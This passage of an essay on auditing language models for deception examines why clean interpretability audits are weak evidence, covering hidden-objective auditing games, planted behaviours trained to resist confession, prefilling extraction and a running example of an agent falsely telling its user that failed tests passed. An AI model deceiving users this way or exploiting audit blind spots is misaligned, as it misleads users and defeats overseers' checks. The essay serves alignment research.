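
The second needs the labels to be right and the list of features to be complete. Neither is safe to assume, since in *The Secret Agenda* most of the features with deception labels were inactive during most of the lies. Taken literally, the statement is also hard to believe, because a language model that can write a good story about a liar presumably represents deception somehow. An auditor who finds no trace of it should suspect the tool. The auditor's real question is whether the model uses such a feature when it chooses its own actions, and watching the feature isn't enough to answer that.

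The third statement also assumes that a model disposed to deceive people would have a feature for it. This assumption is false if the disposition is tacit, and it helps little if the disposition depends on an alien feature that nobody has labelled. A disposition also includes what the model would do in situations that the 1,000 tasks left out. Behavioural tests can support the third statement without relying on the second.

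The fourth requires the auditor to rule out every other dangerous disposition, as well as harm that involves no bad disposition, such as the harm done by the agent that saved every password it came across. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates how many premises this takes. Its misalignment argument has eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely, and the alignment assessment supports only one of that claim's four sub-claims. The other main claims include that models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that safeguards would probably limit several kinds of harm, and that Anthropic has thought of the right threats.

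### How much should a clean audit change your mind?

Let *p* be the chance that a model has the property before the audit, *s* the audit's sensitivity, and *f* the fraction of innocent models that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' theorem,

*P*(property | clean audit) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, so *p* is 10%. The audit flags 5% of the 900 non-deceptive models and passes the other 855. If the auditor's concepts match the models', sensitivity is 90% and 10 deceptive models pass. If they don't match, sensitivity is 20% and 80 deceptive models pass.

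| Do the concepts match? | Deceptive models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 10 | 10 / 865 = 1.2% |
| Certainly not | 80 | 80 / 935 = 8.6% |
| Even odds | 45 | 45 / 900 = 5.0% |

If the auditor knows that the concepts match, a clean audit is very good news. If the auditor knows they don't match, a clean audit should lower the estimated chance of a problem only slightly, from 10% to 8.6%. An auditor who can't tell which case applies should lower it to 5%.

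The obvious response is to run more audits. Suppose five audits in a row come back clean, and the odds of a match are even. About 696 of the 900 innocent models would pass all five (900 × 0.95⁵). The number of deceptive models that pass depends on whether the audits share their concepts. If they do, then either all five match or none does, and

100 × (0.5 × 0.1⁵ + 0.5 × 0.8⁵) ≈ 16.4

deceptive models pass. That leaves a 2.3% chance that a model with five clean audits is deceptive. If each audit instead has its own independent chance of matching, only

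100 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 1.8

deceptive models pass, and the chance is 0.26%, about nine times lower.

Nearly all of the 16.4 come from the half of cases where the concepts don't match, because the first audit or two would have caught nearly all the others. After that, most of the remaining risk is that the auditors are looking for the wrong thing, and repeating the search does little to reduce it.

The 20% figure may also be too high. Suppose sensitivity under a mismatch is only 5%, as it was for the feature that detected betrayal in fiction. An audit is then no more likely to flag a deceptive model than an innocent one, so a clean result in those cases is no evidence against deception. If a match is as likely as not and every audit uses the same concepts, the chance of deception never falls below 50 / 950, or 5.3%, however many audits come back clean.

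The calculation also assumes that audits using the same concepts make independent errors. Rerunning one probe on the same transcripts gives the same answer. Five teams using different software might learn little more than one team would if they all trained their probes on instructed lies or relied on labels from similar language models. The lower figure holds only if the audits start from different places. One could start from the training data, another from unexplained behaviour, and another from the features with the largest effects, whatever their labels.

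### Why it's hard to measure sensitivity

The example assumed that we know the audit's sensitivity. To measure it, we would need to run the audit on cases that really are deceptive and count how many it catches. Researchers don't have a set of such cases for strategic deception because of the labelling problems that Smith and colleagues identified.

Mislabeled examples can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a researcher collects 100 conversations labeled as deceptive, but 60 are really role-play. A probe flags all 60 role-play conversations and 8 of the 40 deceptive ones. Its measured sensitivity is 68%, but its sensitivity to real deception is 20%. With the other numbers from the example above, the researcher would think a clean audit leaves a 3.6% chance of deception when it actually leaves 8.6%.

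One way to label deception is to count only cases where the model's chain of thought states an intent to deceive. Smith and colleagues think this gives sound labels for current models, but any deception the model doesn't write down is labelled honest. A probe could score perfectly on such a test by detecting words about deception, and the test couldn't be used to distinguish it from a probe that detects deception itself.

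Another way is to train a model to have some hidden behaviour, creating a "model organism", and check whether an auditor can find it. Smith and colleagues were optimistic about this approach at the start of their project but became less so. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does and may produce only a reflex. Researchers can also try to plant a belief by training the model on documents in which it is true, but they then have to find out whether the model believes it, using the same methods they would use on any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they lose much of the behavioural evidence that the model holds it.

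A further problem with planted cases, and a more important one for concept mismatch, is that the people who plant a behaviour start with a description of it in words. They use the description to produce training data, and later to decide whether the auditor's answer is right. So the test covers only properties that someone has already named, and estimates sensitivity mostly for cases where the concepts match. It provides little evidence about the mismatched cases in the other row of the table, because nobody can write training documents about a feature that humans have no concept for.

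Planted cases can still test for some kinds of mismatch, because the people who plant a behaviour choose what it is but not how the model produces it internally. A model might implement "flatters the user" in a way that nobody expected, and an audit could miss the flattery for that reason. But they can't test for dangers that nobody has thought of.

Detectors trained on simple cases might work well on strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues don't claim that they will fail. But developers would want evidence that they work before pausing a deployment because of a detector's result, and they should presumably want the same evidence before going ahead because of one.

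### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) reports a test in which one group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective and four teams tried to find it. The teams didn't know the objective or how the group had trained the model.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and are supposed to imitate human judgment. The group invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on fake articles, abstracts and memos describing all 52 errors, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then also exploited the other five, and even new errors described only in its prompt. So it seems to have learned a general aim of doing whatever it believes reward models score highly, rather than 47 separate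 habits. The group also trained it to hide this aim when questioned.

Marks and colleagues define a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including new ones. They don't require the model to represent the objective internally, though their results suggest that it may. The right answer in this game was therefore a version of the third statement, which is about a disposition, rather than the second.

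To win, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to its knowledge of reward model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | What happened | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | Found an SAE feature for reward model errors, which led to the fake documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | Catalogued odd behaviours, then found a feature for reward model errors | 31 |
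| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no SAEs | Got the model to reveal keywords, then searched the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Failed, and identified under 15% of the behaviours | Over 70 |

A single researcher solved the game for Team 1 by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looking at which SAE features were active. After going through almost 200 features, the researcher found one whose strongest examples were about errors in reward models. Those examples came from the fake documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the main training corpus.

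Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. They began the answer with a pretend private note that broke off after "I should remember not to mention", and sampled hundreds of continuations. Several mentioned reward models, or an Oxford study that existed only in the fake documents. The team had found the documents slightly earlier by searching for an invented person's name that the document generator overused. That search wouldn't work in a real audit, but they were about to search for "reward model" anyway.

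Team 4 came close to finding the hidden objective at times. They noticed, for example, that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But they couldn't see the training data, so they couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model to have each of its quirks. An outside auditor in the same position might spend 70 hours on a model and honestly report no evidence of a hidden objective.

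All three teams with data access succeeded, but three is a tiny sample. An audit that detects *n* out of *n* cases could, at the usual 95% confidence level, have a sensitivity as low as 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 37% for three cases. Establishing a sensitivity of at least 90% would take 29 detections without a miss. The three teams also weren't independent tests, since they all investigated the same model and found the same documents.

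### Did the teams find a concept or trace the data?

After the game, Marks and colleagues compared eight techniques. They now knew the answer, so they had to guess whether a real auditor would have thought of the successful searches.

| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| Keyword search of the training data | Worked for phrases like "AI model", but usually failed for combinations of words describing an error |
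| Semantic search (ranking documents by similarity of meaning) | Often worked for descriptions of an error, but usually failed for examples of the behaviour |
| Prefilling | With one prompt, 11% of answers mentioned reward models or the training method based on them |
| Having the model write as someone other than the assistant | 1.2% of conversations revealed the errors when it wrote the user's part; 11.4% of completions did when it continued plain text about the assistant |
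| Inspecting active SAE features | Worked for descriptions of concerning behaviour and for some examples of it |
| Finding features that cause a behaviour | Worked with strong steering, though the direction of the effect was often the reverse of what they expected |
| Inspecting features active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn | Two of the 83 features that were nearly always active concerned reward model errors |
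| Adding random noise to the activations | Under 1% of answers revealed anything |

Marks and colleagues found that semantic search with Team 1's sentence also retrieved one of the fake documents, in 20th place. This search used a small, separate model, not the one under audit. Team 1 might therefore have succeeded only because the SAE detected that the sentence and the documents were both about badly behaved AI systems, not because it revealed a secret in the model's activations.

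SAEs did better when the auditor started from the behaviour. Searching the training data with a recipe that inexplicably contains chocolate mostly returns recipes. But when the model writes such a recipe, some of the active features are for reward model errors, so the SAE connects the behaviour to documents that don't resemble it.

The teams succeeded mainly by tracing data. None of the winners started with the right concept. Team 1 started with "potentially concerning behaviors", a phrase suggested by the game's instructions, and learned about reward model errors by reading the passages that activated a feature. This is encouraging if you are worried about mismatch, because it means auditors can find a concept they didn't have when they began.

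But they could do this only because they had access to documents that explained the concept in English. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with data access. If a model had learned the same objective from rewards alone, a feature for it might be most active on a mix of recipes, poems and computer code. An auditor would then have to work out what the examples had in common, with no document to explain it.

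### Later testbeds

One model and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, so later researchers built larger collections of models and replaced the human auditors with AI agents. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and it counted as successful if any of its ten final guesses was right.

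An agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, and it didn't look at activations. Tools that read or change activations helped only with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For those models, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.

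How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, agents found the behaviour 51.3% of the time in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The lower rate is close to the 20% I assumed for mismatched concepts, even though someone had described every behaviour in advance. With a sensitivity of 22.2%, a clean audit in the earlier example would leave an 8.3% chance of deception.

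Even these rates are flattering in one respect, because the agent knew there was something to find. The benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a model that has none. Sheshadri and colleagues did see false leads, though, because models they steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

Some of the failures look like small cases of concept mismatch on the auditor's side. One model became much peppier as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy and gave the wrong answer. For the model that faked programming solutions, agents saw SAE labels that mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

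How often an audit finds a planted behaviour can depend on how researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then examined the models with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time for models that had learned a quirk by imitating another quirky model's answers.

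Detection averaged 10.8% with the most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into a normal stage of post-training. The strongest results also generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which auditors of a real frontier model may not have. Szablewski and colleagues tested only models with about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger ones. But the study shows that an audit's sensitivity to a behaviour, measured on one planted model, may not apply to another with the same behaviour.

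Other testbeds suggest that audits often succeed because the model reveals what the auditor is looking for in its own output. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about gender, race and other matters in models and had an agent look for them. When the agent had no internal tools, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often the models mentioned the bias in their chains of thought. *Pando* (2026) trained models to follow a hidden decision rule and controlled whether they explained their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. Access to the internals helped only when a tool could isolate the features that the decision depended on.

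*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will also help with ones that arise naturally. So far, auditors have detection rates for planted behaviours, but none for strategic deception that a model developed by itself. The rates for planted behaviours depend heavily on the tool and the model's training. Reported averages range from about 5%, for some of the models that Szablewski and colleagues trained by imitation, to about 87%, for the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tried on their easiest models.

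### Features that a model uses but barely shows

An audit can also miss a feature because the feature makes up only a small part of the model's activity. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of binary digits. The answer to one was a simple linear function of the digits, and the answer to the other was a complicated nonlinear function. The network learned to answer both perfectly, even for strings it hadn't seen.

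In the layer just before the answers, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for about 5%. The network relied on both equally, but a search for the main patterns in its activity would show clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no sign of the hard one.

This happens partly because networks tend to learn easy features first. When researchers trained the network on the hard question first, the gap narrowed. A nonlinear feature can also take several non-equivalent forms, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

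Lying has the same structure as exclusive-or. In the false test report example, the model might represent the tests as passed or failed, and it might report either result. The report is a lie only if it differs from what the model represents. Whether the tests passed and what the report says could both be easy features, even though the mismatch between them is a hard one. A model might not compute the mismatch at all, and if it does, the mismatch could be much less visible than either of the other two features.

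SAEs would probably share this bias, since they are trained to reconstruct as much variance as possible. An SAE that captured 90% of the variance could still leave out the hard feature entirely. A probe is less prone to this problem because it can pick up a weak signal if the auditor has labelled examples. So the tools that can find features nobody has named are also the most likely to miss the hard ones.

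Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect and neglect others that matter just as much. Steering doesn't fully solve this, because researchers can steer only with features they have already found. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the contribution of others, making that feature look like the only cause.

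Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy version of one scheme, you choose a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a single binary digit *m*, you calculate

*c* = 101*q* + 2*r* + *m*

where *q* and *r* are random whole numbers and *r* is small. To decrypt, you divide *c* by 101, take the remainder, and check whether it is odd (1) or even (0). With *q* = 7 and *r* = 3, the digit 1 becomes 714. With *q* = 4 and *r* = 2, the digit 0 becomes 408. Someone without the secret number can add these to get 1,122. Dividing by 101 leaves 11, which is odd, so the result stands for 1, the exclusive-or of the two digits. They can also multiply them to get 291,312. That leaves 28, which is even, so it stands for 0, and this is the correct answer to "are both digits 1?"

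The system does the right calculation at every step, but an observer can't tell what 714 or 1,122 stands for. If a model worked like this, an auditor could record every activation and still find no readable features. Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that real networks encrypt their computations. Calculating this way is too slow for many practical uses, and similar limits on efficiency may push networks towards more readable formats. But the example shows that an auditor who finds no readable features can't conclude that the system lacks the information.

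### How developers word a negative finding

Developers report their audits in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. Some of the wording stays close to the measurements. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scale Anthropic used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test conversation, and a judge scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for states such as awareness of being tested. A score of 1 means "the state is absent from the readouts".

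This careful wording makes a claim about the readouts, not about the model, so it is a version of the first statement. The summary figure is easier to misread. Anthropic reported that 43% of conversations scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, which means the readouts connected the state to a choice the model made. The other 57% include conversations where the state was present but the investigator didn't connect it to anything, so they aren't all cases in which the model was unaware of the test.

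Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, goes further and reports that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This summarizes the alignment findings as a whole, not activations specifically. It describes the model's properties, so it is closer to the third statement, and a reader needs to know how well the tests would have detected any concerning new ones. The same card reports that Anthropic had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, which is close to the fourth statement.

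By September, the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems had made Anthropic less certain, so it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In its assessment of those incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. The audits missed a serious problem that nobody had planted, but this doesn't show that they used the wrong concepts. The situations they included may just not have been realistic enough.

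The search for further incidents produced a more informative negative finding. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

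This shows what Anthropic searched, what it searched for, and that the method caught all four known cases. By the earlier formula, four out of four is still compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%, and the known cases may have been the easiest to find. But the first stage of the search looked for things like public web addresses, and there is little doubt about what counts as a public web address.

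## Which audit questions still have answers

Auditors can fairly easily tell whether a transcript contains a public web address. The question "Does this model contain deception?" is much less clear, and better tools won't help if it has no answer. Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if it has exactly one solution and small changes in the data change that solution only slightly.

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea of a well-posed problem in 1902, although according to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009) someone else first stated all three conditions together. Predicting effects from causes is generally a well-posed problem, but inferring causes from effects generally isn't. Audits do the latter, working from a model's activations and behaviour back to whatever produced them.

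*Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (Li, 2026) applies the conditions outside mathematics. A survey may try to measure a trait that does not exist, incompatible theories may explain the same observations, or a conclusion may depend on which data the researchers left out.

Instability can make a question useless even when it has exactly one answer. Suppose an auditor wants to divide the blame for false test reports between two features that are nearly always active together. When both have a strength of 1, they raise the rate of false reports by 2 percentage points. When the second is 1% stronger, the rate rises by 2.01 points. If *x* and *y* are the effects of the two features, then

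*x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.01*y* = 2.01

so each feature contributes 1 point. But if the second measurement had been 2.02, then *x* would be 0 and *y* would be 2. A change of half a percent in one measurement moves all the blame to one feature. Li calls problems like this ill-conditioned.

A yes-or-no question can't be perfectly stable, because a tiny change will always change the answer in some borderline case. For an audit, it is enough that reasonable methods usually agree on the answer. The table applies this standard to "Does this model contain deception?"

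| View | Is there an answer? | Is there only one? | Does it survive small changes in method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models learn largely human concepts | Yes | Mostly, apart from borderline cases such as the switch from Alice to Bob | It should, but results so far depend heavily on the probe's training examples |
| Models also use concepts humans have no words for | Only if the model has a close enough concept | Not always, since several of the model's categories may partly overlap with deception | Probably not, because slightly different examples may pick out a different category |
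| Safety properties belong to no single internal state | Not from the model's internals alone | Only once the auditor specifies the user and the setting | Only while the model's surroundings stay the same |
| Deception is a pattern in behaviour | Yes, if "contain" means "show" | Usually, though two descriptions may fit every test so far | More likely if the tests are varied |
| Belief and goal talk should be dropped | No | Doesn't arise | Doesn't arise |

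The question of whether a model represents deception is easiest to answer on the first view, but the literal answer is then nearly always yes. A better question is whether the model uses that representation when generating replies, though it is harder to find evidence that supports only one answer.

### Several explanations for one false report

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this result with interpretability methods that find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. It argues that better statistics would not fix the deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can fit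 all the evidence.

A question is identifiable if the evidence you could gather would single out one answer. Suppose you judge an explanation *e* by how well it predicts the results of various experiments *q* on a model. Its average error is

*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(the model's result for *q*, *e*'s prediction for *q*)

where *D* measures how far apart the two are. The explanation is identifiable if only one *e* has the lowest error.

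The paper describes a tiny network in which this fails. The input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. In an audit, *X* = 1 could mean that tests have failed and the user can't see the log, and an output of 1 could mean a false report.

Three explanations predict the network's behaviour perfectly: node *A* produces it, node *B* produces it, or both do. An auditor who prefers the simplest explanation still can't choose between *A* and *B*. Switching off one node at a time can mislead the auditor, because the other node takes over and the auditor may conclude that neither matters.

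The auditor can test these explanations by setting *A* to 1 when *X* is 0. The network then makes a false report, which rules out the explanation that only *B* matters. Doing the same with *B* rules out the explanation that only *A* matters, so the auditor should conclude that both do. Adding experiments can only shrink the set of explanations that fit, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which experiments will separate those that remain. The paper recommends that, until someone finds those experiments, auditors report the whole set, for example by saying that either pathway would be enough.

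A realist might reply that a network runs one particular algorithm, whether or not we can identify it. The paper doesn't dispute this, but points out that identifying the algorithm still requires evidence that singles it out.

Some audit questions are much less vulnerable to this mismatch. A model's average score on a specified set of tasks is identifiable, and so is the effect of a fully specified intervention. However, a component's large effect doesn't establish that the mechanism is located there. This suggests replacing "Does this model contain deception?" with questions that have identifiable answers. There are at least five ways to do this, all of which can be applied to an agent that sees two tests fail and tells its user that everything passed.

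### Vary what the agent appears to believe

The auditor can change what the agent has reason to believe and see how its report changes. Suppose the auditor varies whether the agent's copy of the log includes the failures and whether the user can see the full log. These invented figures add a second row to the eliminativist auditor's example, and show how often the agent reports a pass:

| Agent's copy of the log | User can't see the log | User can see the log |
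|---|---|---|
| Shows two failures | 40% | 5% |
| Stops before the failures | 90% | 90% |

If the agent doesn't know about the failures, it makes the same mistake whoever is reading, but if it does know, hiding the log from the user adds 35 percentage points. An honest error wouldn't produce that pattern. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith argue that strategic deception has to depend on the model's beliefs about what other agents think and how they will respond. A model trained to always say that the sky is green isn't strategically deceptive, because its listener doesn't affect the answer.

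Defenders of all five views could accept these figures, even if they disagreed about what to call the pattern. But the result may be as sensitive to wording as Shkolnikov's trading-system results. The auditor should therefore choose a range of wordings in advance and report how much the results vary across them.

Varying one belief at a time is also hard, since a sentence about who can see the log may also make the agent suspect a test. The agent may also have learned a habit of being accurate whenever a prompt mentions a visible log, which would produce the same table without any plan to mislead.

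### Test the component capabilities

Angelou and Smith list five component capabilities of strategic deception:

| Capability | In the failed-tests case | An honest use |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the world | Predicting what will follow from reporting a pass | Planning a repair |
| Modelling itself | Recognising whether this is a test or real use | Saying which tasks it can't do |
| Modelling the user | Working out that the user hasn't seen the log | Explaining a fault at the right level |
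| Pursuing a long-term goal | Keeping later messages consistent with the false report | Finishing a long project |
| Hiding its reasoning | Leaving the failures out of its written reasoning | Keeping confidential information private |

An agent can plan a lie based on a wrong prediction, so its model of the world needn't be accurate. Angelou and Smith cite an experiment in which an AI model seems to have done so. They count hidden reasoning as a requirement only if someone is monitoring the model's chain of thought.

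These capabilities are common, so an auditor can collect examples of a model keeping track of what a user knows without waiting for it to scheme. The examples are also easier to label, because the transcript usually shows whether the user has seen the log. If a capability turns out to be tacit, Angelou and Smith suggest training a classifier to recognise when the model is using it, without trying to understand the mechanism.

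If the agent can't keep track of what its user has seen, its false report probably isn't a strategic attempt to exploit the user's ignorance. But Angelou and Smith think that language models probably already have the capabilities for such an attempt to some degree, and a good honest assistant would have most of them too. The danger comes from how these capabilities combine, so the auditor would still have to show that the agent's representation of the user's ignorance affects what it reports, perhaps by suppressing that representation and checking whether the agent then discloses the failures.

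### Change a structure without naming it

The auditor doesn't have to name the feature that three labellers called "software errors", "deadlines" and "quotation marks" to ask what the agent does when the feature's strength changes. This works even for an alien feature, since researchers can identify a structure without interpreting it. Once the auditor has specified the feature, the size of the change and the set of tasks, the average effect has only one correct value.

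The auditor also needs to know whether the effect is unusual. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for comparing a result with those from randomised networks, and an auditor could use it with random directions. If *k* out of *B* random changes of the same size have at least as large an effect, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 random directions and no match, *p* is about 0.01.

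The answer to this question gives the auditor little evidence about what would happen under a different intervention. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised. You need a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, suppressing a feature may change nothing because another feature takes over, as in the network with two nodes. The auditor could suppress features in pairs, but a dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs.

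An average effect doesn't explain a particular incident. Joshi and colleagues distinguish "Does changing this reduce the behaviour?" from "Would changing it have prevented the behaviour this time?" People investigating an incident usually want to answer the second question, which requires further assumptions about what would have stayed the same.

The main problem with leaving a feature unnamed is that auditors will find it hard to guess where else it matters. If suppressing it makes the agent admit to failed tests, the auditor still doesn't know whether the feature also affects expense reports or security reviews. The feature's number in one dictionary also won't help anyone find it in the next version of the model.

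### Coin a word and test it

The auditor could give the feature a new name instead of using a misleading one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should coin words for machine concepts and describe a way to teach such a word to a model.

A language model reads each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word *w* with its own embedding *E*_w, freeze the rest of the model, and use pairs of responses to

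minimise the average of ℒ(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻) by changing only *E*_w

Here *x* is a prompt containing the new word, *y*⁺ is a response that fits the intended concept, and *y*⁻ is one that doesn't. The loss ℒ is low when the model prefers *y*⁺. The model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In their first test of a machine concept, researchers had a Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones to stand for whatever Gemma considered good. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for an "extremely good" answer using the new word, and 3.2 when asked for an "extremely not good" one. In the example they give, it responded to the second request by refusing to provide a tiramisu recipe, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers. The effect is small, but we can learn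 something about the model's standards from it.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained words for seven concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers. On average, each word closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the training data.

They also asked the model what the words meant, then used its answers in place of the words. Long descriptions, which another model compiled from the first model's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average, while the first synonym the original model offered closed only 25%. This test is useful for audits because it checks whether a description has the right effect on the model, not just whether it sounds plausible.

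Some descriptions worked without making sense to people. The model produced "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym.

Most of these concepts were familiar ones chosen by the researchers, so the results don't show that the method can name an alien feature. The closest example was a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Prompts containing the word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts containing examples instead.

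The results also give some support to the view that our existing vocabulary is sufficient, since long descriptions worked nearly as well as new words. In the earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues accept that such descriptions may exist for any concept, but point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time you mentioned one. A short word is also easier to combine with others, though this doesn't always work well. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one word for short answers and another for answers aimed at children. The words closed 95.5% and 69.2% of the gap when used separately, but 84.5% and 23.4% when used in the same prompt. When the researchers asked the model to describe the word for answers aimed at children, it sometimes invented other words, such as "poornessily".

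For the false test report, the auditor could train a new word, "vell", on reports the agent writes with the unnamed feature active and with it suppressed, then ask for a "vell" expense summary. If the agent misstated only the items that nobody was likely to check, this would suggest a meaning that none of the three labels captured. But the word will pick up anything that distinguishes the two sets of reports, including their length or tone. Several meanings may fit the training pairs, so the identifiability problem returns.

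A coined word can also control an unwanted trait. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) builds on a method in which developers train a model on harmful examples with a prompt that asks for the harmful behaviour. The model learns to associate the behaviour with the prompt and shows it less without the prompt, but anyone who types the prompt can bring it back. Africa and Holmes replaced the prompt with a coined word and removed the word before deployment. In a Qwen model trained this way on reckless sports advice, the English prompt produced misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% after training with an English prompt.

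The method also worked for reward hacking and partly for programs that cheat on their tests, but it failed for sycophancy and harassment. Vennemeyer and colleagues' results suggest that sycophancy combines several internal states. This may make it harder to tie to one word, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. None of 21 typed prompts substantially restored the reckless advice on sports or finance. An automated search that used the weights to find prompts restored much of it in one model and some in another, but failed in the third. An auditor who could only chat with these models might wrongly conclude that the behaviour was gone.

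### Start from the harm

The auditor could instead start with harmful outcomes and look for internal variables that predict them. Suppose a developer has records of 10,000 coding tasks, and in 200 of them a user released faulty software after the agent falsely reported that the tests had passed. The auditor compares the agent's activations in those 200 tasks with its activations in the rest. The log and the agent's message are enough to label each case, so nobody has to decide what the agent believed. The auditor doesn't need a name for the predictive variable either, so this approach could find an alien feature.

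The labels group honest mistakes with deception, which is acceptable if the aim is to prevent faulty releases but not if the auditor needs to know how to retrain the agent. A detector for rare outcomes also raises many false alarms. If 200 of 10,000 cases are harmful, and a detector catches 180 of them but also flags 5% of the rest, only 27% of its 670 alarms are correct. For catastrophic outcomes, there may be no past cases to learn from.

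A variable can also predict harm without revealing anything the model has learned. In one experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers trained probes on activations from BERT, an early language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The probes did better than guessing at every layer. But the researchers could not statistically distinguish the results at any layer from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. An auditor should make the same comparison before treating a predictor of faulty releases as part of the agent's decision-making.

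A predictor that passes this check may still fail in a new setting. For example, it might have detected that the user was inexperienced, and inexperienced users may be more likely to release software without checking it. Some researchers judge interpretability tools by their success on practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that this success supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on those tasks but fail at the real goal. The auditor could steer the variable to see whether the false reports change, and test the predictor on a different group of users.

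### What happens to intent?

Someone could object that none of these questions is about whether the agent meant to mislead its user, which is what made the false report worrying. A careless agent and a scheming one might make the same number of false reports. The careless agent will probably keep making similar mistakes, but the scheming one may behave well while people are watching and later hide something much worse than a failed test.

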